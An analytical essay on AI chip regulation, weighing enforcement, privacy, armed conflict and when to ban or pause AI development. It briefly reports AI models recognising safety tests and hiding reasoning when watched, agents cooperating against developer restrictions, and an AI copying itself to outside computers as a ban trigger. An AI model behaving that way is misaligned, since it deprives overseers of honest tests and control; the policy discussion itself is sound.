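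A permanent promise not to restrict home computers would be harder to keep, especially if the safe limit falls over time, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Chips also do more each year with the same electricity, so a household socket will eventually power computing that now requires a data centre. But if the government promised nothing, people would not know what they would be allowed to keep. It could instead fix each limit for a set period, perhaps five years, and compensate owners if the next limit is lower. Hobbyists would still not know what they could own in 2040, but they would know how long a computer bought today was sure to stay legal.

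## Enforcement, privacy and concentrated power

A law can specify exactly which computers hobbyists may keep, but officials still have to enforce it by counting chips, visiting data centres and punishing owners who hide hardware. Critics fear that a government with these powers could spy on its citizens or make itself impossible to remove, and that one country might attack another over its chips. The danger to privacy depends largely on what inspectors need to see.

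### What inspectors would have to check

Registration is the least intrusive policy. Owners tell the government how many AI chips they have and where, and inspectors confirm this without looking at any data. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could start visiting sites immediately if owners let them in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes less laborious methods. An auditor could direct a video tour, although the owner might fake the pictures with AI. A trusted server could also time a chip's replies. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server.

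Under a limit on training, inspectors also need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. They can often tell without reading anything, because training requires much faster links between chips than inference does. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that slow cables could let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Their draft is more intrusive for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would have to show inspectors all its code and training data, and both an American and a Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing.

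A limit on what people do with finished models is much harder to enforce without spying, because stopping people from using AI to design a virus, or a better AI, requires knowing what they ask it. Scher and colleagues wrote that models available in August 2025 didn't seem able to advance superintelligence much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work, by the company's count, and it may soon be able to substantially automate AI development. Scher and colleagues say governments will then have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

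Inspectors can enforce an ownership limit without reading anyone's conversations, but they have to look for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Police would sometimes have to search private premises to enforce a limit of 16 H100s.

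A production halt would require inspecting far fewer places, because most AI chips come from a TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run. Inspectors could recognise the chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, but they would learn nothing about the chips people already have.

| Policy | What inspectors check | Where they look | Must they know what users are doing? |
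|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | That declared chips are where the owner says | Data centres | No |
| Limit on training | Whether chips are training a model, and how large the run is | Data centres, continuously | Only for runs that need approval |
| Limit on uses of finished models | What people ask the models to do | Data centres, continuously | Yes |
| Ownership limit | Whether anyone has more chips than the law allows | Anywhere that could hold a few servers | No |
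| Production halt | Whether factories are making AI chips | A few factories and their suppliers | No |

### Uranium, Xanax and AI chips

David Schneider-Joseph, who blogs as thedavidsj, thinks controlling compute is especially likely to lead to permanent dictatorship at a time when democracies are already weakening. Supporters of control often reply that governments have managed uranium for decades without becoming tyrannies. He argues that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can monitor uranium without monitoring everyone who uses electricity. By contrast, AI chips have countless legitimate uses, so officials who want to stop only the dangerous uses have to monitor everyone. He spent months searching for a technical way to identify dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

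This is a strong objection to policing what people do with AI, but a much weaker one to registration or a production halt, because neither depends on telling good uses from bad. Schneider-Joseph himself accepts some export controls and rules that make sellers identify their customers.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander prefers to compare chip regulation with the rules for controlled medicines. Factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax, a tranquilliser, must register, accept inspections and guard against theft. Pharmacists also record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. A month's supply still costs about $14, and companies keep developing new versions of controlled stimulants. Alexander, a psychiatrist, admits that the rules are a great nuisance to doctors and patients, who deal with forms, missed prescriptions and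 sometimes severe shortages. But he doesn't think the rules have turned the country into a dystopia, and he expects chip factories to be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and they belong to larger companies.

He estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory burden. The estimate is rough. A footnote gives his own guess as from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's as from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's as from the 60th to the 97th. Even the highest of these figures implies a lot of paperwork for one industry, which is far short of a police state.

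The comparison works well for factories and data centres but is less reassuring about privacy, because the medicines database records which patients take Xanax. A similar record of what people ask an AI would reveal far more about them, because they use AI for work, medical questions and personal problems.

Alexander replies that companies already watch these conversations. In February 2026 a gunman killed eight people in Canada, and OpenAI then disclosed that it had closed the killer's account months earlier over violent posts. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, and the company decided not to. Alexander says Plan A would end this kind of monitoring, because it calls for companies to keep no record of consumers' conversations.

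### Who could read the conversations

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* disputes how much privacy people would have under Plan A. It says the plan would put optical taps on the connections inside data centres, which governments could use to read what people ask AI and what it answers. At most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a firm promise to consumers that no records are stored. Up to 100 million would come with a weaker, probabilistic promise, and up to 100 billion more would come with none. If the world reached all three limits, the firm promise would cover about one-millionth of its AI computing power.

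The critic also says that Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop either superpower from leaving the deal but none to make governments respect the privacy rules, so governments could abandon those rules and keep the taps. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, by the technology policy researcher Jai Vipra, describes the same danger in controls built into chips. It gives the example of facial recognition, which police can introduce to find missing children and soon use for mass surveillance. Vipra adds that the country controlling the chips could secretly leave itself a back door or make some chips that nobody else can monitor.

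Séb Krier, who works for an AI developer and once worked for the British government, raised similar objections in a post that *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes and answers. He thinks states, rather than companies, have been responsible for the worst abuses of power more often than the plan assumes. In his view, the plan's inspections would detect a country breaking the deal but wouldn't prevent a government from misusing them.

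One reply is that the American government can already look inside data centres. On this view, the president can also take control of a company through the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls. Taps would let foreign governments and the public see what the American government can already see, including the code that trains the models.

The reply underestimates how much the present obstacles protect people. One reader noted that the government normally needs a good reason to make a company hand over conversations, and without one would have to lie to get them. With a tap, it could read them directly. Another reader pointed out that a president who uses existing powers loses political support, and that the government might lose in court. Publishing training code would help people catch a company that builds a biased model, but it wouldn't expose an official who reads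 a journalist's questions.

One author later acknowledged that Plan A involves governments in AI more than the present system does, and called this "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects governments to behave badly. Another said the plan would still work if the no-records promise covered a much larger share of AI use. Wider coverage would help, provided someone independent could check that governments were keeping the promise.

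### The ban on new open-weight models

People can avoid both companies and governments by running an open-weight model on their own machine. A hospital that does this never has to send patient records elsewhere. Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Nobody would search computers for old ones, so Alexander says the ban has nothing to do with surveillance, but he still calls it "a genuine cost to freedom".

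The loss may be smaller than it looks. Training a recent open-weight model cost more than $100 million, and Alexander doubts that companies will give models away if training one costs $10 billion. Few people run open-weight models at home today. But the critique compares these models to strong encryption, which protects even people who don't normally use it. If plenty of others use it, the government can't treat its use as a sign of guilt, and anyone who starts to fear the government can switch to it.

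Plan A would replace open weights with open algorithms. Companies would have to publish the research behind their models, so that others with enough chips could build something similar. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading developer's compute. But Alexander worries that a less idealistic government would ban open weights and never require companies to publish their methods. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he says those companies always comply when the United States asks.

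Krier thought it was misleading for the authors to describe their plan as close to compulsory open source. They answered that openness matters mainly because outsiders can check the model, and that training code and data are easier to check than billions of parameters. They also prefer publishing algorithms to publishing finished models, because a criminal can remove a finished model's safeguards with far less compute than it takes to train one. But one author admitted in the comments that people would need AI's help to fully audit the database holding most of the training data. Published algorithms also do little for the hospital, which can't afford to train its own model.

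A Plan A author told the critic that the plan would work without the ban. When another reader objected that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, the author agreed that they probably would eventually, but thought that defences built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst outcomes. The case for the ban therefore depends mostly on how good those defences would be, and less on whether governments could track the chips.

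### Who would settle disagreements

Plan A would also let the United States and China shut down each other's AI chips, a threat meant to deter both from cheating. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for explaining this threat in detail but saying little about how the two governments would settle a dispute before either carried it out. In the plan's scenario for 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until China agrees.

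The critic argues that countries sign agreements to avoid this kind of contest. The World Trade Organization, for example, has formal procedures for disputes. Few leaders would let a rival switch off a large part of their economy without knowing how the two sides would resolve a disagreement. The critic also doubts that the authors could easily add a tie-breaking rule, because a rule that suited one superpower would probably be unacceptable to the other. The Plan A co-author who defended settling disputes case by case invited the critic to suggest something better.

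MIRI's draft treaty would require a government accused of breaking the rules to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change the limits for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from the executive council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. Those two countries could amend the treaty by themselves, while others could only make recommendations. A Brazilian university, for example, would have to follow rules made by two governments that Brazilians can't vote out.

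The procedures also don't constrain those two governments very well. A surprise inspection requires the council's unanimous approval, so China and the United States could each veto one on their own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies to check on the other.

### Would removing the chips need less surveillance?

Krueger thinks governments can avoid most of this by removing the chips and closing the factories early. He argues that if they wait, dangerous AI will become cheaper to build, and governments will have to watch more and more people.

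The arithmetic supports him if algorithms keep improving quickly. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a machine as fast as one PlayStation 5 could do the work of such a cluster in about six years. If they became only 1.5 times as efficient every year, this would take more than 16 years. To keep control after that point, inspectors would have to worry about machines in people's homes. Removing AI chips early would slow this improvement by leaving researchers less hardware for experiments.

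Krueger accepts that governments might have to watch former industry workers to make sure they weren't starting again in secret. He says this would be nothing like mass surveillance, but that depends on whom they watched. Scher and colleagues estimate that the main AI chip companies employ around a million people, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial. Watching a few thousand engineers would be unpleasant for them but wouldn't affect most citizens. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre began doing for former Soviet nuclear scientists in 1994.

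Enforcers of a chip ban might not need to watch individuals. Krueger says that no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring companies would be cheaper for the same reason. AI researchers are harder to leave unmonitored, because a few of them could make progress with ordinary computers. The MIRI draft, which leaves chips in use but bans some research, would have American and Chinese officials interview researchers and track where they work.

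Krueger is probably right that ordinary users would have more privacy if there were no AI chips to police, but getting rid of the chips would be more intrusive than he suggests. A total ban would require police to find the small collections that are hardest to trace. A generous buyback would bring in many of them, but some owners would refuse to sell. If the law also counted powerful gaming cards as AI chips, the search would extend to millions of homes.

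### Armed conflict

The MIRI draft explicitly allows enforcement by force. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence and sanctions or diplomacy had failed, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They would have to explain each attack publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat had gone. They could not occupy territory or change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out makes attacks less likely, because countries know what will happen if they cheat.

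Two other provisions make it more dangerous. Members must assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A country that secretly trained a model like DeepSeek-R1, which people can already download, could therefore be attacked. The executive council would review each attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

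Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Those attacks didn't cause a world war, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, while China and the United States have both nuclear weapons and most of the world's AI chips. The treaty would be most dangerous if one of them suspected the other of cheating, couldn't get an inspection approved and thought it had only weeks to act.

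Taiwan makes a conflict even more likely, because TSMC's most advanced plants are there and China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

Plan A's shutdown switches would kill nobody directly, an advantage over air strikes, but governments might also be more tempted to use them. The critic imagines China using them because its economy relied less on AI than America's, or an unstable president using them on impulse. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but nothing comparable can show that an AI has become too dangerous, so leaders would have to rely on experts who disagree.

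Leaving AI unrestricted might also lead to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival that was close to dominating the world through AI, if necessary by attacking its data centres. Krueger fears that a sudden AI disaster would frighten governments into such sabotage with no agreement in place. A treaty could prevent an attack if its members trusted the inspections, but if they didn't, they could use the treaty as a pretext to attack.

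### The power that a ban might prevent

Unrestricted development could itself concentrate power. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, but they think the present course is much worse. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology. Alexander expects one company to win the race and collect most of what people now earn in wages. The government might then merge with the company or seize it, or the company might overthrow the government.

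Krier objects that taking power from companies and giving it to the state doesn't solve the problem. History gives him good reason to fear the state. But past dictators needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, and a ruler with sufficiently capable AI might need very few of them. A limit that kept AI below that level would protect people from their own government as well as from companies, as long as the government followed it too.

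A reader of the critique argues that whatever plan the public supports, the governments carrying it out will prefer an otherwise identical version that gives them more power. They could keep the taps on data centres and drop the privacy rules, for example. A Plan A author replied that several governments, some of them democracies, would still be much better than one dictator. This is true, but the reader's argument is a good reason to prefer limits that give officials little to misuse. Closing a chip factory, unlike tapping every data centre, gives a government no new way to read people's messages.

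A government can include both dangers in the break-even condition by defining *q* as the risk that the ban adds minus any risk of dictatorship or war that it removes. As an invented example, suppose that unrestricted AI has a 4 per cent chance of leading to permanent dictatorship and that a ban would halve that chance. If enforcing the ban added a 1 per cent chance of dictatorship or nuclear war, *q* would be minus one percentage point, and the ban would make people safer even if AI could never cause extinction. If enforcement added 3 per cent, *q* would be plus one point. A ban that removed a quarter of the extinction risk would then be worthwhile only if that risk were above 4 per cent, before counting any delay to medicine or loss of income.

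## Whether to act now or wait

A government that thought the danger serious enough for a ban would still have to choose when to impose it. It could close the chip factories now, or watch how AI develops and close them later if the evidence of danger grew stronger. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open its option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in 1974 for land development. Nobody can restore a flooded valley, so a government should be slower to approve a dam than the expected profit alone would justify, because it may learn later that the valley was worth more.

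Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, can favor either waiting or banning AI chips now. A government that waits avoids a needless ban if AI proves safe. But waiting can also remove the option of a ban, because a catastrophe might come first or chips might spread so widely that no ban could work. A ban can also be hard to undo if chip engineers have found other jobs by the time the government changes its mind.

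David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described a similar dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing course is slow and expensive. A government could have restricted cars easily in 1905, when few people foresaw how many deaths they would cause. By 1960 the deaths were obvious, but whole suburbs depended on cars.

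Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they prove wrong. By that standard, a ban that mothballs chip factories is better than one that demolishes them, and a register of chips is better than either.

### A two-step model

A simple two-step model shows how much the choice between banning now and waiting depends on *m*, the chance that waiting makes a ban too late. The model also uses *p*, *r*, *L* and *C* from the break-even condition. In the first step, the government bans chips or waits. In the second, everyone learns whether AI would cause a catastrophe. If it would, a government that waited imposes the ban if it still can.

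Waiting saves people the ban's cost, *C*, whenever the danger turns out not to be real, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. It harms them when the danger is real and the ban comes too late, which has a probability of *p* × *m*. They then lose the *rL* years that the ban would have saved, less the *C* they would have paid for it. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *m* × (*rL* − *C*)

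The earlier "cheap ban" takes 0.1 years of life from each person and saves ten if the danger is real. If *p* is 5 per cent, waiting saves 0.095 years on average, or about 35 days, but acting now is better once *m* exceeds about 19 per cent. If the ban also slows medicine and takes 2.1 years in total, waiting is better at every *m*, because it saves almost two years on average, while the loss from being too late averages less than five months even if *m* is 100 per cent.

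| Probability of catastrophe (*p*) | Cheap ban: act now if *m* is above | Ban that slows medicine: act now if *m* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Never | Never |
| 3% | 33% | Never |
| 5% | 19% | Never |
| 10% | 9% | Never |
| 30% | 2% | 62% |
| 50% | 1% | 27% |

Even if a ban would do little harm to people's wellbeing, a government that accepted the median AI expert's risk estimate of 3 per cent would impose it now only if waiting carried at least a one-in-three chance of leaving it too late to act. Someone as worried as Kokotajlo, who thinks AI will more likely than not turn against people, should impose such a ban almost at once.

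In the model, a ban does the same harm and works equally well whenever it starts, as long as it starts in time, and it adds no danger of its own. The model also leaves the government no way to lift a needless ban. If the government could lift it, and it became clear whether the ban was needed after people had suffered only a fifth of the harm, the 19 per cent threshold would fall to about 4 per cent. An early ban is therefore much easier to justify if it is easy to lift.

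### What a government would learn by waiting

The least realistic assumption is that waiting reveals whether the danger is real. Suppose a real danger has only a 50 per cent chance of producing a convincing warning in time. A missed warning has the same effect as a ban that comes too late, so an *m* of 10 per cent effectively becomes 55 per cent. That is well above the 19 per cent threshold, so the government should impose the less burdensome ban now. False alarms also weaken the case for waiting, but less. If a safe AI had a one-in-five chance of looking dangerous, the threshold would fall only from 19 to 15 per cent.

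There are good reasons to doubt that tests will resolve the uncertainty about AI's risks. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's Astra model recognized about half the time that it was in a safety test. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

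Bostrom includes imperfect tests in one of his models. A system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time, and one with a 10 per cent chance fails 10 per cent of the time. Such tests soon expose a terrible system, but they are slower to distinguish between these two, since the safer one is less than twice as likely as the riskier one to pass five tests in a row. The tests still help because they let a decision-maker launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures, which a fixed launch date would not allow.

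People have learned a good deal by waiting over the past year. Before July 2026, nobody had seen hundreds of agents cooperate against their developer's restrictions. Another year will probably show how far AI can automate its own development, but probably not whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Whether a ban gets harder each year

Krueger argues for closing the industry now because the measure works less well the longer governments wait. More factories learn to make advanced chips, more chips leave those factories, and any chips that governments miss can run more powerful models. Plan A estimates that untraced chips were equal to about 330,000 H100s at the end of 2025. If the world's stock doubled every year and the untraced share stayed the same, they would equal 2.6 million H100s after three years. With algorithms also improving by a factor of 1.5 to 3 a year, they could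 do 27 to 216 times as much work as the untraced chips could at the end of 2025.

The industry is also gaining defenders, as Collingridge would expect. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so ordinary savers can now lose money directly if governments restrict it. Each new data centre adds suppliers and customers who would oppose closing it.

Other changes would make a later ban easier. No government is ready to impose one today, but a frightening incident could produce the political support. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines is also unlikely to end within a year or two. Nobody has estimated *m*, but waiting one year seems much less dangerous than waiting five.

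In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander calls strong but still speculative action "a perfectly reasonable response to still-speculative threats". He expects Plan A's strict rules only in 2028 or 2029, when the danger is clearer, but suspects that governments will impose many of the same restrictions sooner, for worse reasons.

His timetable leaves little time for delay. In Plan A's scenario, an intelligence explosion is already in sight by then. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, notes that AI can change completely in the several years Congress may need to pass a law. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. If that forecast is roughly right, a government that starts drafting its law in 2029 might finish too late.

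### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom counts the deaths that happen while people wait for advanced AI. About 62 million people die each year, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths.

His timing model balances those deaths against the progress of safety research. Let *d* be people's present chance of dying each year (2.5 per cent), *e* their chance after superintelligence goes well (0.07 per cent), and *s* the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. The best time to launch is when that risk has fallen to

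(*d* − *e*)/(*d* + *s*)

If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, this comes to about 19 per cent. These are the best delays that the formula gives for several starting points:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls by 1% a year | Risk falls by 10% a year | Risk falls by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

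Long delays make sense only if the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during the wait for almost no benefit. If it works very quickly, a short delay is enough. These results count only people alive today and give a year of life the same value whenever it comes. If people care less about the distant future, the prospect of living for centuries matters less and the best delays get longer.

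Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once developers have a system that is nearly ready to launch, because they could test the actual system and use it to help with the work. He imagines very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about another year, and slow progress after that. A pause at that stage would therefore improve safety more than one of the same length today. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in many of his cases developers should even hurry to reach that stage.

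The best launch date also depends on a person's age and health. Someone who is old or seriously ill may not live to benefit from a safer launch in 20 years, while a healthy teenager can easily wait. Bostrom argues that a government should accept an earlier launch if it gives extra weight to the worst off. He notes that grandparents may prefer a later date for their grandchildren's sake, and grandchildren an earlier one for their grandparents' sake.

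All this counts against banning chips now, because a ban would use up years of delay while safety research is relatively slow. But a late pause requires developers to stop when competition is fiercest. Bostrom acknowledges that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for long by itself. He suggests that the United States and China might both suspend large training runs for a fixed time while inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. They could hardly arrange that in a few weeks unless someone had already worked out how to inspect the data centres.

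### Amodei's waiting periods

Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow AI down without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Common Dreams (2026) summarises the law he proposes instead:

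- companies would assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally;
- independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones;
- outside evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like an employee's;
- companies would wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor;
- companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

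According to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*, a government agency could extend the waiting period considerably. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter period, 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. This suggests that even a short delay can be useful, though the number doesn't show how serious the issues were.

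The proposed waits are short compared with what Amodei thinks would help. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying in September that an extra year or two, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. If a company produced a much better model every six months, four waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most eight to 12 months over two years, and four waits of 14 days would add eight weeks. The real delay would be shorter, because staff could keep working with older models during the waits.

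Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that works on AI safety, told TechCrunch that the proposals would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time, because nobody can reliably tell which will become dangerous. They fear that companies would carry on as before with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them. He says the one federal bill it has supported would have done none of what they call for.

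In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the worry about authoritarian states as an objection to an American pause that China didn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. This is a fair request, because a worldwide chip ban, if it worked, would stop the authoritarian states too. Amodei's other reasons against a pause, the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely, would still apply.

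Amodei's plan is a careful way of waiting. Users would lose very little, and compulsory tests might produce a warning that companies would otherwise miss or keep to themselves. But American companies could keep buying as many chips as they liked, so the plan would do little to stop a ban from becoming harder. He does support the three export-control bills that congressional leaders hope to pass, which would slow the spread of chips to China.

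### Temporary bans that became permanent

People might accept an early ban more readily if they trusted it to end. The evidence from past moratoria is mixed. In 1974, a group of American biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic engineering experiments. Seven months later, scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, and most of the work resumed. In 2014, the US government stopped funding some experiments that might make flu and other viruses more dangerous. It began funding them again in 2017 under a new review process.

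Other moratoria have lasted far longer than many people expected. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling and promised to reassess this by 1990, but the suspension is still in force, and lifting it requires a three-quarters majority. A 1976 California law barred the state from approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a proven way to dispose of their waste. The federal government never did, and the law was still in force almost 50 years later.

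The genetic engineers had a strong incentive to write rules that would let them return to work, and they largely controlled the process, while California's power companies had to wait for somebody else to solve a problem. A chip ban that lasted until researchers had proved superintelligence safe would resemble the California law, because nobody knows what would count as proof. At first, a powerful industry would press to end the ban. But if governments dismantled that industry, as Krueger proposes, few companies would be left to do so.

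Bostrom suggests another way a ban could become permanent. The officials who decide when to lift it will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they can afford to wait another few decades. By then, new officials of the same age will feel the same way. Competition would normally break this pattern, but an international body that controlled all AI development might face none. He also thinks a ban that grew out of popular hostility to AI would be harder to end than one officials designed for a practical purpose.

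Even a small chance that a ban becomes permanent changes the result of the two-step model. Suppose the average person would lose 20 years of life under a permanent ban, a small fraction of what Bostrom thinks is at stake. If the ban with a *C* of 0.1 years has a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent, *C* rises to 0.3 years, and acting now is better only if *m* exceeds 59 per cent, up from 19. At a 2 per cent chance, waiting is at least as good as acting now, however likely it is that waiting would be too late.

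A government could reduce this danger by giving the ban an expiry date. The American ban on many semi-automatic weapons, passed in 1994, ended after ten years because Congress didn't renew it. With an expiry date, supporters of a ban have to persuade the legislature to renew it, whereas Sanders's data-centre moratorium would continue until Congress passed new laws to end it. But an expiry date encourages companies to keep their engineers and stockpile parts, and a distracted legislature might let the ban lapse while the danger from AI was still growing.

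A ban that came too early could also make a later one harder. Bostrom warns that people might decide the first ban had been pointless and refuse to support another when they needed it. Campaigners who demand a ban and don't get it run a similar risk, since each year without a catastrophe makes their warnings easier to dismiss.

### Steps that keep a later ban possible

A government can also try to make *m* smaller. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop "the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI research. They didn't ask for a slowdown now. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, want policies that would do little harm if the danger proved overblown. The institute also concludes in a report that some preparation is justified despite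 substantial uncertainty.

In the two-step model, preparation can be better than either a ban or simple waiting. Suppose again that *p* is 5 per cent and the ban does little harm, but that *m* is 30 per cent. People lose an average of 35 days of life each from a needless ban, and 54 days from waiting, because the ban may come too late. If preparation lowered *m* to 10 per cent, they would lose only 18 days from waiting, and preparation would be the best choice as long as it took less than another 17 days from each person. Alexander guesses that registration and inspection would add a few per cent to the price of AI chips, which is surely far below that limit. But the fall in *m* is invented, and the case for preparing depends on it.

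Registering chips would probably lower *m* somewhat, because officials would know where most of the hardware was and the untraced share would be less likely to grow. But registration wouldn't stop companies from buying more chips or researchers from finding better algorithms. Research on verification could matter more, because the United States and China are unlikely to stop together unless each can check on the other. This research would also inconvenience hardly anyone, since it mostly means paying engineers to design and test inspection methods.

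Governments can begin without a treaty. Plan A puts international coordination first and serious domestic rules afterwards, but AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be better in practice. American officials could learn how to inspect data centres at home before they had to persuade China to accept inspections.

Preparation has drawbacks too. Police could use a register to find chips if a later government decides to confiscate them, and owners who expect this have a reason to hide hardware before registration begins. A law that guaranteed compensation would weaken that incentive. Preparation might also become an excuse for never deciding. In June, Amodei wrote that safety advocates had so far concentrated on steps that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls, and that these were not enough.

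### Triggers fixed in advance

Legislators could avoid endless postponement by deciding now what evidence would trigger a ban. For example, a law might halt the production of AI chips if an AI system copied itself to outside computers and its developer couldn't remove it within a week. Companies would know what to avoid, and hobbyists would know that nothing would happen to their hardware before the ban took effect. The government also wouldn't have to start a political argument over a ban during an emergency.

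The companies' own triggers are weak. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. A law could bind every developer in a country, so none could use a domestic competitor as an excuse, but they could still point to competitors abroad.

Governments can also act badly when they have no defined trigger, as with the temporary ban on Claude Fable in June 2026. thezvi reports in *AI #173* that the White House imposed the ban because of a supposed way around the model's safeguards, which turned out to consist of asking it to fix faulty code. Older models easily found the same weaknesses. Officials showed that they could stop a product within hours, but a rule written beforehand might have kept them from doing so for a poor reason.

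A good trigger must be something inspectors can measure and companies can't easily disguise. Test scores are a doubtful choice if models behave differently when they detect a test. Hardware quantities are easier to check, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as algorithms improve. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June proposals would have officials review the thresholds for regulation at least once a year and eventually base them on what models can do.

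Legislators could also set a trigger to act when a ban is about to become impossible, even if AI has done nothing alarming. They might act if inspectors could no longer account for 98 per cent of AI chips, or if someone showed that 16 H100s were enough to train a model as capable as today's best. This kind of trigger addresses *m* directly, and governments could monitor it without agreeing on the probability of extinction.

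A later legislature can always override a trigger. In 2011 Congress tried to bind itself with automatic spending cuts that would start if its members failed to agree on how to reduce the deficit. They failed, and the cuts began in 2013, but by 2019 Congress had voted four times to loosen the spending limits. A chip ban would face stronger opposition than those cuts did, so a trigger would work best if it first required only a modest step, such as stopping new chip deliveries for 90 days while Congress decided what to do next.
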